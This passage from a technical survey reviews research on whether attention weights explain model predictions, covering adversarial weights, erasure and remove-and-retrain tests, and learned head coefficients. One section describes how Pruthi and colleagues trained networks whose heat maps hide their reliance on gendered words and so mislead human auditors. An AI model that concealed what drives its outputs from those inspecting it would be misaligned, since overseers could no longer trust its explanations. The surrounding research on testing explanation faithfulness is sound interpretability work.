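In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from the adversarial weights. They objected first that a network learns its attention layer together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed the attention layer and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a working network could have these weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a heat map can be an explanation without being the only one. An average IMDB review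 has 179 words, and the network combines 179 weighted hidden states into a single number. Many sets of weights will give that number, but the network still computed one of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the two-class datasets. In the first, they trained LSTMs with uniform weights, so that every word counted equally. If such a network does as well as one with learned weights, the task doesn't need learned attention, and the dataset is unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions. On both news datasets, uniform weights lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They therefore dropped those datasets, which include the hockey and baseball texts with the lowest correlations above.

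Next they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were similar across networks on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the adversarial weights for those patients look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the heat maps, because the words highlighted for these patients depend partly on the random starting point.

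The third test froze the attention weights from a trained LSTM and used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately, so the network gets context only through the weights.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
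| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, with the largest gain on the diabetes task. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task. But the LSTM computed them after reading the whole text, so they may also carry information about context that the simple network could not get otherwise. The test measures how useful the weights are to another network, not how the LSTM used them.

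The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new network, a, to match the predictions of the original network, b, while its attention weights moved away from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and a larger λ rewards distance more. With λ at 0, the new network's weights stayed close to the original's (an average JSD of 0.04 to 0.10), so training only to match the original's predictions did not move the weights far. With larger values of λ, the networks reached an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51, and their F1 scores were no more than 0.01 below the originals'.

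How much further the weights could move depended on the dataset. On IMDB, one network reached a JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, so its heat maps were almost entirely different with no loss in F1. On the diabetes task, raising the JSD from 0.409 to 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. For the same distance between weights, predictions also changed more than in Jain and Wallace's search, so they had exaggerated how easily the weights can change.

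Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simple network. They infer that the attention layer learns something about the words during ordinary training that an adversary cannot easily reproduce. Anaemia is an exception, which they attribute to the skewed data and to adversarial weights that had changed less. They still accept that alternative weights exist for whole working networks, and that this should make anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction cautious.

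### Training a network to conceal what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also objected to weights that no network produces, since nobody would ever see them in a heat map. They asked whether a dishonest developer could train a network whose real heat maps mislead an auditor. They chose a set of words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

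$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log\!\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here I is the set of positions of the chosen words. The penalty is 0 when these words get no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches 1.

For each task, Pruthi and colleagues also trained a network on texts with the chosen words removed or anonymised. If a penalised network scores higher than this network, it must still be using the words. The table gives percentages for a moderate penalty (λ = 0.1). In the BERT rows, the penalty applies to whichever head gave the chosen words the most weight.

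| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, no penalty | Weight on the words, no penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Weight on the words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Physician or surgeon, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Gender of a biography's subject, LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
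| Film review plus an unrelated sentence, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |

The gender task gives the clearest result. Its labels depend only on pronouns, yet the LSTM classifies every biography correctly with almost no attention weight on them. In the film-review task, the chosen words were the entire review, and penalizing attention to them lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 16 points but barely changed BERT's. In another task, predicting whether a reference letter led to a university place, a stronger penalty lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 77.5% to 74.2%. This was slightly below its score without the chosen words, so it had probably stopped using them.

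Pruthi and colleagues found that the simpler networks avoided the penalty in two ways. In the LSTM, content from a pronoun passes into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer, and those words then receive the attention weight. When the researchers set the weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A network without recurrent connections cannot pass content between words in this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for pronouns, which made a sizeable contribution even when multiplied by tiny weights. The norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues should reveal the effect of these longer vectors, but it would miss the LSTM's method because it would attribute the pronoun's content to the neighbouring words.

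The manipulated maps also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 predictions each from an ordinary LSTM, from one trained with their penalty, and from one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method. All three networks used gender to tell physicians from surgeons. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary heat maps, but 0% when they saw either kind of manipulated map. They rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary maps and 2.67 for the maps from the penalised network. The maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method got only 1.00, because they usually put all the weight on a single uninformative word. Three students is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

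### Not unique and not faithful

The adversarial weights show that attention weights are not unique, which the algebra for long texts also implies. The learned weights are still a correct record of how the network averaged its hidden states.

When "waste" is dark in a heat map, people usually conclude that the prediction depended on that word. The adversarial weights show only that the prediction did not depend on giving a high weight to the hidden state at "waste". The hidden state at "was" may contain much of the same content, so the weight could move there and the network could still use the word "waste". The experiment therefore does not show whether the word itself mattered.

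The two trained adversaries also have different implications. Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This counts against faithfulness only if networks that make the same predictions must also use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption, which is doubtful here because the new networks have different parameters. The result from Pruthi and colleagues does not need the assumption because it concerns a single network and its own weights. Their gender classifier gives pronouns almost no weight but cannot classify gender without them, so its heat map is unfaithful as a ranking of the input words. This proves that attention can fail as an explanation, but not that it fails in networks that weren't trained to produce misleading weights.

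### What an unchanged output can mean

If changing the attention weights doesn't change the output, one explanation is that the network makes little use of its attention layer. The uniform-weights test supports this explanation for the news datasets.

Another explanation is that the hidden states are alike, so any weighted average of them gives much the same result. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. It was 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, and 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, which lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy changed little on most datasets (from 89.5% to 88.5% on IMDB), but it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN articles. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output of these LSTMs markedly,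 whereas it changed the output of ordinary LSTMs little on several datasets.

This is good evidence that similar hidden states help explain the results of the shuffling test, but they are probably not the whole explanation. For vectors of equal length, a conicity of 0.43 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.2 between two hidden states, so the states are far from identical. The penalty may also have changed the networks in other ways, for example by making each hidden state more specific to its own word. In the retrained LSTMs, punctuation received 3.1% of the attention on Yelp reviews, down from 28.6%.

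The scale used to measure the output also matters. The final layer computes a score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 6.2 gives a probability of 0.998, and a score of 4.4 gives 0.988. New attention weights could therefore cut the score by 29% and still keep the change in probability within Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01. So when a prediction is confident, their test can treat the output as unchanged even though the evidence inside the network has changed considerably.

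In a transformer, later layers may compensate for a change in an earlier one. This could not happen in the LSTMs above, which have only a final layer after attention.

### Changed weights in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention weights in four text generators: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They tested whether models keep track of context through function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). If so, more attention to these tokens should help. They added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, in all layers and heads, before the softmax.

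At the largest δ, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model. The effects were mostly absent or unhelpful:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None (at best +0.33, not significant) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Between +2.82 at 15 tokens and −1.53 at 40 tokens |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 | None |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to −5.03 at 10 tokens |

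In OPT, gains at short distances roughly cancelled losses at long ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it, and that function tokens help through the content of their hidden states. They support this with another experiment, in which they inserted commas at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, the commas reduced the probability of a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, and random words reduced it by 0.029. Inserting a comma adds a new hidden state, whereas increasing attention only makes more use of existing ones. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

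The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that two seeds are too few to establish harm in the larger Llama model. They also acknowledge that they checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had little effect at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where a lack of benefit would matter most.

Even the check at five tokens is hard to interpret. Adding 2 to a score multiplies that token's term in the softmax by 7.4. If function tokens initially held a fifth of a head's attention, each one's weight would more than triple, far exceeding a 24% increase. The starting value for OPT (0.0113) also equals the average that Dangal and Shakya report elsewhere for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included tokens other than function tokens.

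The paper also doesn't make clear what the percentage points measure. It presents them as changes in "degradation", which it defines only as the fall in attention with distance. If that definition applies to this experiment, the table describes attention and not the quality of predictions.

Dangal and Shakya also compared how well models recall a name from a set of similar facts. At 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and Llama 3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. Attention falls by 81.7% at that distance in OPT and by 89.7% in Llama, so the model that keeps more attention also recalls more. Dangal and Shakya argue instead that the recall results are the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

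Changing every head at once could hide differences between heads, since more attention to commas may improve the output in one head but draw attention away from an important token in another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that steers only 100 heads, because this improves the output more than steering all of them. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods that increase attention to the user's instructions, one in selected heads and the other in all heads, and reports that such methods can make models follow instructions better.

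Changing the attention weights in selected heads can determine a model's answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector that represents a concept to a model's internal state at one of ten marked tokens, then asked the model which token they had altered. They found one or two heads in each model that strongly affected whether it named the right token. In these heads, they moved all the attention at the last position of the prompt to the token just after a different marked token, without editing the values. The model then named that marked token in 63% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 70% for Llama 3.1-8B and 36% for Gemma-3-12B. It still named the altered token in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively.

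The answer therefore depends on where these heads attend, at least for this task. But putting a weight of 1 on a single token is a much larger change than adding a small bias, so the contrast with Dangal and Shakya may reflect the size of the change as well as the choice of heads.

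## Experiments that remove tokens or attention weights

An erasure test removes the tokens or attention weights that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The network therefore loses information, unlike in a counterfactual attention test, where every word is still available to it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures that many later studies use. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then:

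$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Here m(x∖r) is the probability without those words, and m(r) is the probability when the model sees nothing else.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.92 that "the acting is wooden and the plot is dull" is a negative review, and the explanation picks out "wooden" and "dull". Removing both words lowers the probability to 0.47, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Keeping only those words gives 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.04. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

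An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If either "wooden" or "dull" is enough for the verdict, an explanation that picks only "wooden" has good sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because removing "wooden" leaves "dull" in the input.

Attention ranks every word instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, or kept only those words, and averaged the results. Their main model runs a text through BERT, then an LSTM with one attention layer. They compared attention with gradients, random scores and LIME, which runs the model on many altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to its outputs. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

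| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
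| Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Attention does worse than gradients on comprehensiveness in all five tasks and barely better than random in most of them, a result DeYoung and colleagues emphasise. But it beats gradients on sufficiency in four of the five, though it does worse than random on sentence inference. LIME leads partly because it learns its scores by altering the text, as the test does.

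The benchmark also includes the words that human annotators marked as evidence for each answer. Attention matched these words better than gradients did on six of the seven datasets, so its explanations were more plausible, even where removing its top words had little effect.

### Deleting, masking and blocking

Researchers remove a token in several ways, and the choice affects what the test measures. They can delete it, which shifts later tokens to new positions, or mask it, which keeps the position but replaces the token's vector with zeros or with a marker for a hidden word. Bastings and Filippova call deletion "omission" and masking "occlusion". Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and stop other positions from attending to the token.

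In the "not very good" example, the scores at "good" were 2 for "not", 1 for "very" and 0 for "good", so "not" had a weight of 0.665 and the output was (−0.97, 0.91). Setting the score of "not" to minus infinity before the softmax blocks attention to it. "Very" then gets a weight of 0.731, "good" gets 0.269, and the output is (1.08, 0.73). Setting the weight of "not" to zero after the softmax gives (0.36, 0.24) instead, because the remaining weights add up to only 0.335. Dividing them by 0.335, which is called renormalising, gives 0.731 and 0.269 again.

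The number of layers blocked also matters. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes parts of an image by setting their attention scores to minus infinity in every layer and head. Later positions then can't use the removed parts, and every other token keeps its place. Zeroing a token's weight only in the last attention layer removes much less, because other positions may already hold some of the token's content.

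The amount of computation required also influences the choice of experiment. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure how each sentence of a model's written reasoning affects the later ones in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main method deletes one sentence at a time and reruns the whole model. They also explored zeroing a sentence's attention weights in a single layer and recomputing only a short path from there to the output. This needs only one full run, but it ignores any effect that passes through the layers in between.

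### How many weights have to go

The best-known erasure test of attention comes from Serrano and Smith (2019). *Is Attention Interpretable?* tests only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer receives, which is a lower standard than ranking the importance of the input words.

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to predict the topics of Yahoo questions and the star ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per dataset. One design, the hierarchical attention network, attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the other has a single attention layer over all the words. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, which processes the whole text before attention, with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, and with no encoder. In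 every case they zeroed weights in the final attention layer, renormalised the rest and ran the classification layer again.

In hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder, removing the largest attention weight changed the predicted class for 9% of Yahoo questions, 14% of IMDB reviews and 10% of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Removing a random weight changed it for about 2% to 5%. The largest weight therefore tends to matter more than others, but the network usually reached the same decision without it. These networks typically attend to ten or fewer sentences, so tiny weights alone don't explain the result.

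Redundant evidence explains part of this, since any of several sentences may be enough to determine the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, the decision should change after few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of weight and gradient.

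Removing weights in order of attention usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but gradient order did better. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the texts where gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts. No ranking gave short explanations for the networks that read the whole text and then attended to all its words. In several of these, the median text kept its original class until nearly every weight had been removed.

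Decisions changed after far fewer removals in networks with a convolutional encoder, and after fewer still in networks without an encoder. In the latter, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for their averaging model, and the likely cause of the difference is again the mixing of content between hidden states.

The comparison slightly favors gradients, because the gradient with respect to a weight estimates how the decision changes when that weight changes, which is almost what the test measures. The result is still a fair objection to attention rankings, since a better ranking was available from the same network. Serrano and Smith excluded texts whose class never changed, even after they replaced the attention output with zeros, so their figures on how many weights had to be removed leave out some of the most resistant cases.

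None of these networks was a transformer. The tasks may also have been unusually easy to do without attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which random attention weights hardly affected text classification, but uniform weights made machine translation much worse.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Erasure tests have a weakness that affects every explanation method. A classifier trained on complete reviews may behave erratically on one with half its words missing. Bastings and Filippova point out that the predicted probability may then fall because the text is strange, not because an important word is gone. An odd text can also happen to keep the probability high, which would hide the loss of an important word.

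Suppose a classifier behaves normally on complete texts but gives its original class a probability of 0 whenever words are missing. Any explanation of that classifier gets the highest possible comprehensiveness, whichever words it highlights. Comprehensiveness is therefore useful only for comparing explanations of the same model, and a high score on its own is little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

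Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A researcher removes the top-ranked part of every example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on texts with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input, and lower accuracy means that useful information was removed. DeYoung and colleagues note that ROAR repeats the training for each fraction removed, while their own test reuses one model.

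But the retrained model may rely on different words than the original did. Suppose the original relied on "wooden" and ignored "dull". A model retrained without "wooden" can learn to use "dull" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. Madsen and colleagues developed a version that masks and retrains repeatedly, so later rounds can remove the substitutes as well. The pattern of removed words can also reveal the correct class, if the explanation tends to remove different numbers or positions of words for each class. ROAR is thus better evidence about which words are useful for a task than about which words a particular model used. It is also impractical for a large language model, which would need retraining for every explanation method and every fraction of words removed.

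Another remedy is to hide random words during the original training, so that the model being tested has already been trained on text with gaps. Researchers then don't have to switch to a different model, but this works only if the developer plans for it. Some models go further and are designed or trained to tolerate removal. Most language models in use were not prepared in these ways, so researchers have to test them as they are.

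### Controlling how much information remains

Even if a model handles missing tokens well, a test is unfair if it removes more text for one explanation than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this fault in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two measures for text generators. Both hide tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the explanation's scores. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector with probability 0.8 and otherwise has it replaced with zeros. If the scores are good, the model's next-word probabilities should stay close to the original. Soft-NC reverses the scores, so the same token keeps its vector with probability 0.2, and good scores should make the next-word probabilities change a lot.

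Soft-NS therefore keeps more of the text when a method gives every token a high score. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the model's last-layer attention weights kept 17. Random scores also got a higher Soft-NS (0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention), so they appeared to explain the model better.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

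$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.325. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and are in the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The Grad-ELLM paper compares last-layer attention with several gradient methods, with Value Zeroing, which blanks tokens one at a time, and with its own method, which combines attention, values and gradients. Grad-ELLM resembles contribution weights, but it measures direction by the effect on the predicted word. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher is better in every column. "Keep" is the corrected Soft-NS and "remove" is the corrected Soft-NC.

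| Method | Llama 8B, keep | Llama 8B, remove | Mistral 7B, keep | Mistral 7B, remove | Llama 70B, keep | Llama 70B, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
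| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

After the correction, random scores rank last in every "keep" column, as they should. Attention does better than its reputation suggests. It is close to the gradient methods on the two smaller models, and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama it ranks first on one measure and second on the other.

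Attention looks poor in only one column, and that result depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every method scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ and below 0.82 on the other four datasets. A score above 1 means that blanking part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it, so on BoolQ the measure can't be tracking lost information alone. Without BoolQ, attention and Value Zeroing lead with averages of about 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.50 for random scores.

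Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset, using the same measures they report. This gives their method an advantage over attention, which used only the last layer in every case. They acknowledge that zeroed vectors may still be unlike any natural text. The correction therefore makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs. They report that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5.

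In a separate experiment, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so that hiding a word could not redirect attention to other words. Several gradient methods then beat attention on the "keep" measure. On the smaller Llama, for example, DeepLIFT scored 0.584 and attention scored 0.569. Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive attention but have little effect on the output.

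### Learning which heads to trust

Erasure can also help build an explanation, not just test one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from the observation that attention heads serve different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about the lengths of an American football player's field goals, one head attended to the three distances mentioned in the passage and two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

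Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The text is first divided into sources, which can be tokens or sentences. The score of source i is then:

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here A_ℓh(i) is the total attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the tokens of source i, averaged over the words of the answer. The coefficient θ_ℓh sets how much AT2 relies on that head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

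Suppose a model has two heads and two sources. Head A gives the sources 0.6 and 0.1 of its attention, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Their average attention weights are 0.35 and 0.40, so the second source looks slightly more important. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 2 for head A and 0.1 for head B, the scores are 1.21 and 0.27, so the first source scores much higher.

The coefficients come from erasure experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, for a total of 64,000 model runs. Each ablation blocked attention to a random subset of the tokens, half of them on average, in all layers and heads. For every ablation they recorded the probability that the model would still write a given sentence of its original answer. They then chose the coefficients that maximized the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the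 log-odds of these probabilities. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads, so any improvement comes from learning how much weight to give each head.

They used two measures to evaluate the scores on new examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) repeats the random ablations and computes the Spearman rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The top-5 drop is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed.

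The alternatives were averaged attention, the size of the gradient at each token, and a linear model fitted separately to each example using 32 to 256 ablations of that example. The linear model serves as a near-ideal standard because it measures effects on the same text it explains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini used the passages they were given, on four datasets of news summaries and questions. They also tested how the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, depended on its written reasoning.

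AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and roughly matched the separately fitted models even when those used many ablations. This held on Phi-3.5-mini too, where averaged attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, and those learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly in the other two models. No simple rule, such as "use the last layer", would replace the training.

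Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, trained one coefficient per head on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, and compared the result with five other methods. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
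| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores have a correlation of 0.31 rather than the expected value of about 0, probably because random positive scores add up to more when more regions remain, and the answer is also more probable when more of the image remains. The same effect may explain much of averaged attention's 0.40. The difference between 0.40 and 0.72 is easier to interpret because both methods use the same attention weights and only the coefficients differ. The learned coefficients barely outperform AttnLRP, a stronger competitor than the plain gradients in the AT2 experiments.

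These results show that attention weights contain a good deal of information about which inputs matter. But using that information requires first running thousands of ablations to find out which heads to trust, and repeating them for each new model. Ordinary heat maps, made from one head or from an average, are not calibrated in this way.

A good LDS is also limited evidence of how the model behaves on its full input, because AT2 is trained and tested on the same kind of ablation. It learns to predict how the model behaves with half of its input hidden, even if that behaviour is unusual. A large coefficient for a head doesn't prove that the model uses that head either. The head might attend to the right words, making its weights good predictors, while other heads use those words to produce the output.

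Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. The score is a sum over separate sources, so it misses interactions such as the one between "not" and "good". A model also attends to whatever helps it form probabilities for all possible next words. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" has 0.4, some of the attention will concern "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

### Why use attention at all

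Bastings and Filippova object that other methods already exist for ranking input words, and this objection applies even to calibrated attention. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. The usual defence is that attention requires no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which is still very fast.

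Their reply holds up for short outputs. In Huang and Chan's measurements on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, producing a heat map took 0.31 seconds with attention and 0.63 seconds with input × gradient. Some methods are slower (Value Zeroing took 45 seconds), but nobody has to use them.

For long outputs, the difference in compute is much larger because each part needs its own explanation. At the speeds Kang and colleagues measured, explaining 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 23 minutes with input gradients and 12 seconds with learned coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B, even when it has to recompute the attention weights because fast implementations don't store them. Fitting a separate model to each example takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality. The compute saved therefore makes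 up for the 64,000 training runs after about 2,000 explanations.

This supports using calibrated attention, but not the raw heat map. The alternatives aren't always reliable either. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained a BERT classifier to detect dementia from transcripts of speech and ranked the words with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The classifier was right for 83% of the test transcripts, but masking the top-ranked words changed its prediction only weakly, or even in the wrong direction. Many of those words came from the picture that patients had to describe or from the transcribers' notation. With only 48 test transcripts, the result is weak evidence about gradients in general, but it shows that a gradient ranking needs an erasure test as much as an attention ranking does.

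## Probing attention heads and intervening on them

A token can affect the output through many heads at once, so removing tokens reveals little about what any single head does. To study heads, researchers use probes to look for a recognisable pattern or property inside the model, and interventions to change a head's output and measure the effect.

### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and compared it with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. For example, a head that follows determiners should attend from "the" to its noun. The baseline always chose the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right. The table gives the percentage of correct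 predictions for the best head and the best fixed distance.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Particle to its verb ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("phone book") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
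| All relations, using one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single head follows grammar in general. The head for particles scores highest, but its task is easy because a particle usually comes right after its verb. The head for direct objects is more impressive, beating its baseline by 47 points. The head for noun modifiers does no better than picking the next word.

Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on word vectors and the attention weights of all the heads. It correctly identified the word that governs each word 77% of the time. The same classifier scored 30% with attention from a BERT with random parameters in its layers, and a network that used only word vectors and distances scored 58%. BERT's trained attention weights therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information. The researchers wrote that they wanted to understand what the model had learned, not to explain its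 predictions.

### Control tasks

Most probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors contain the property being tested, or only that the probe learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be number 17. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

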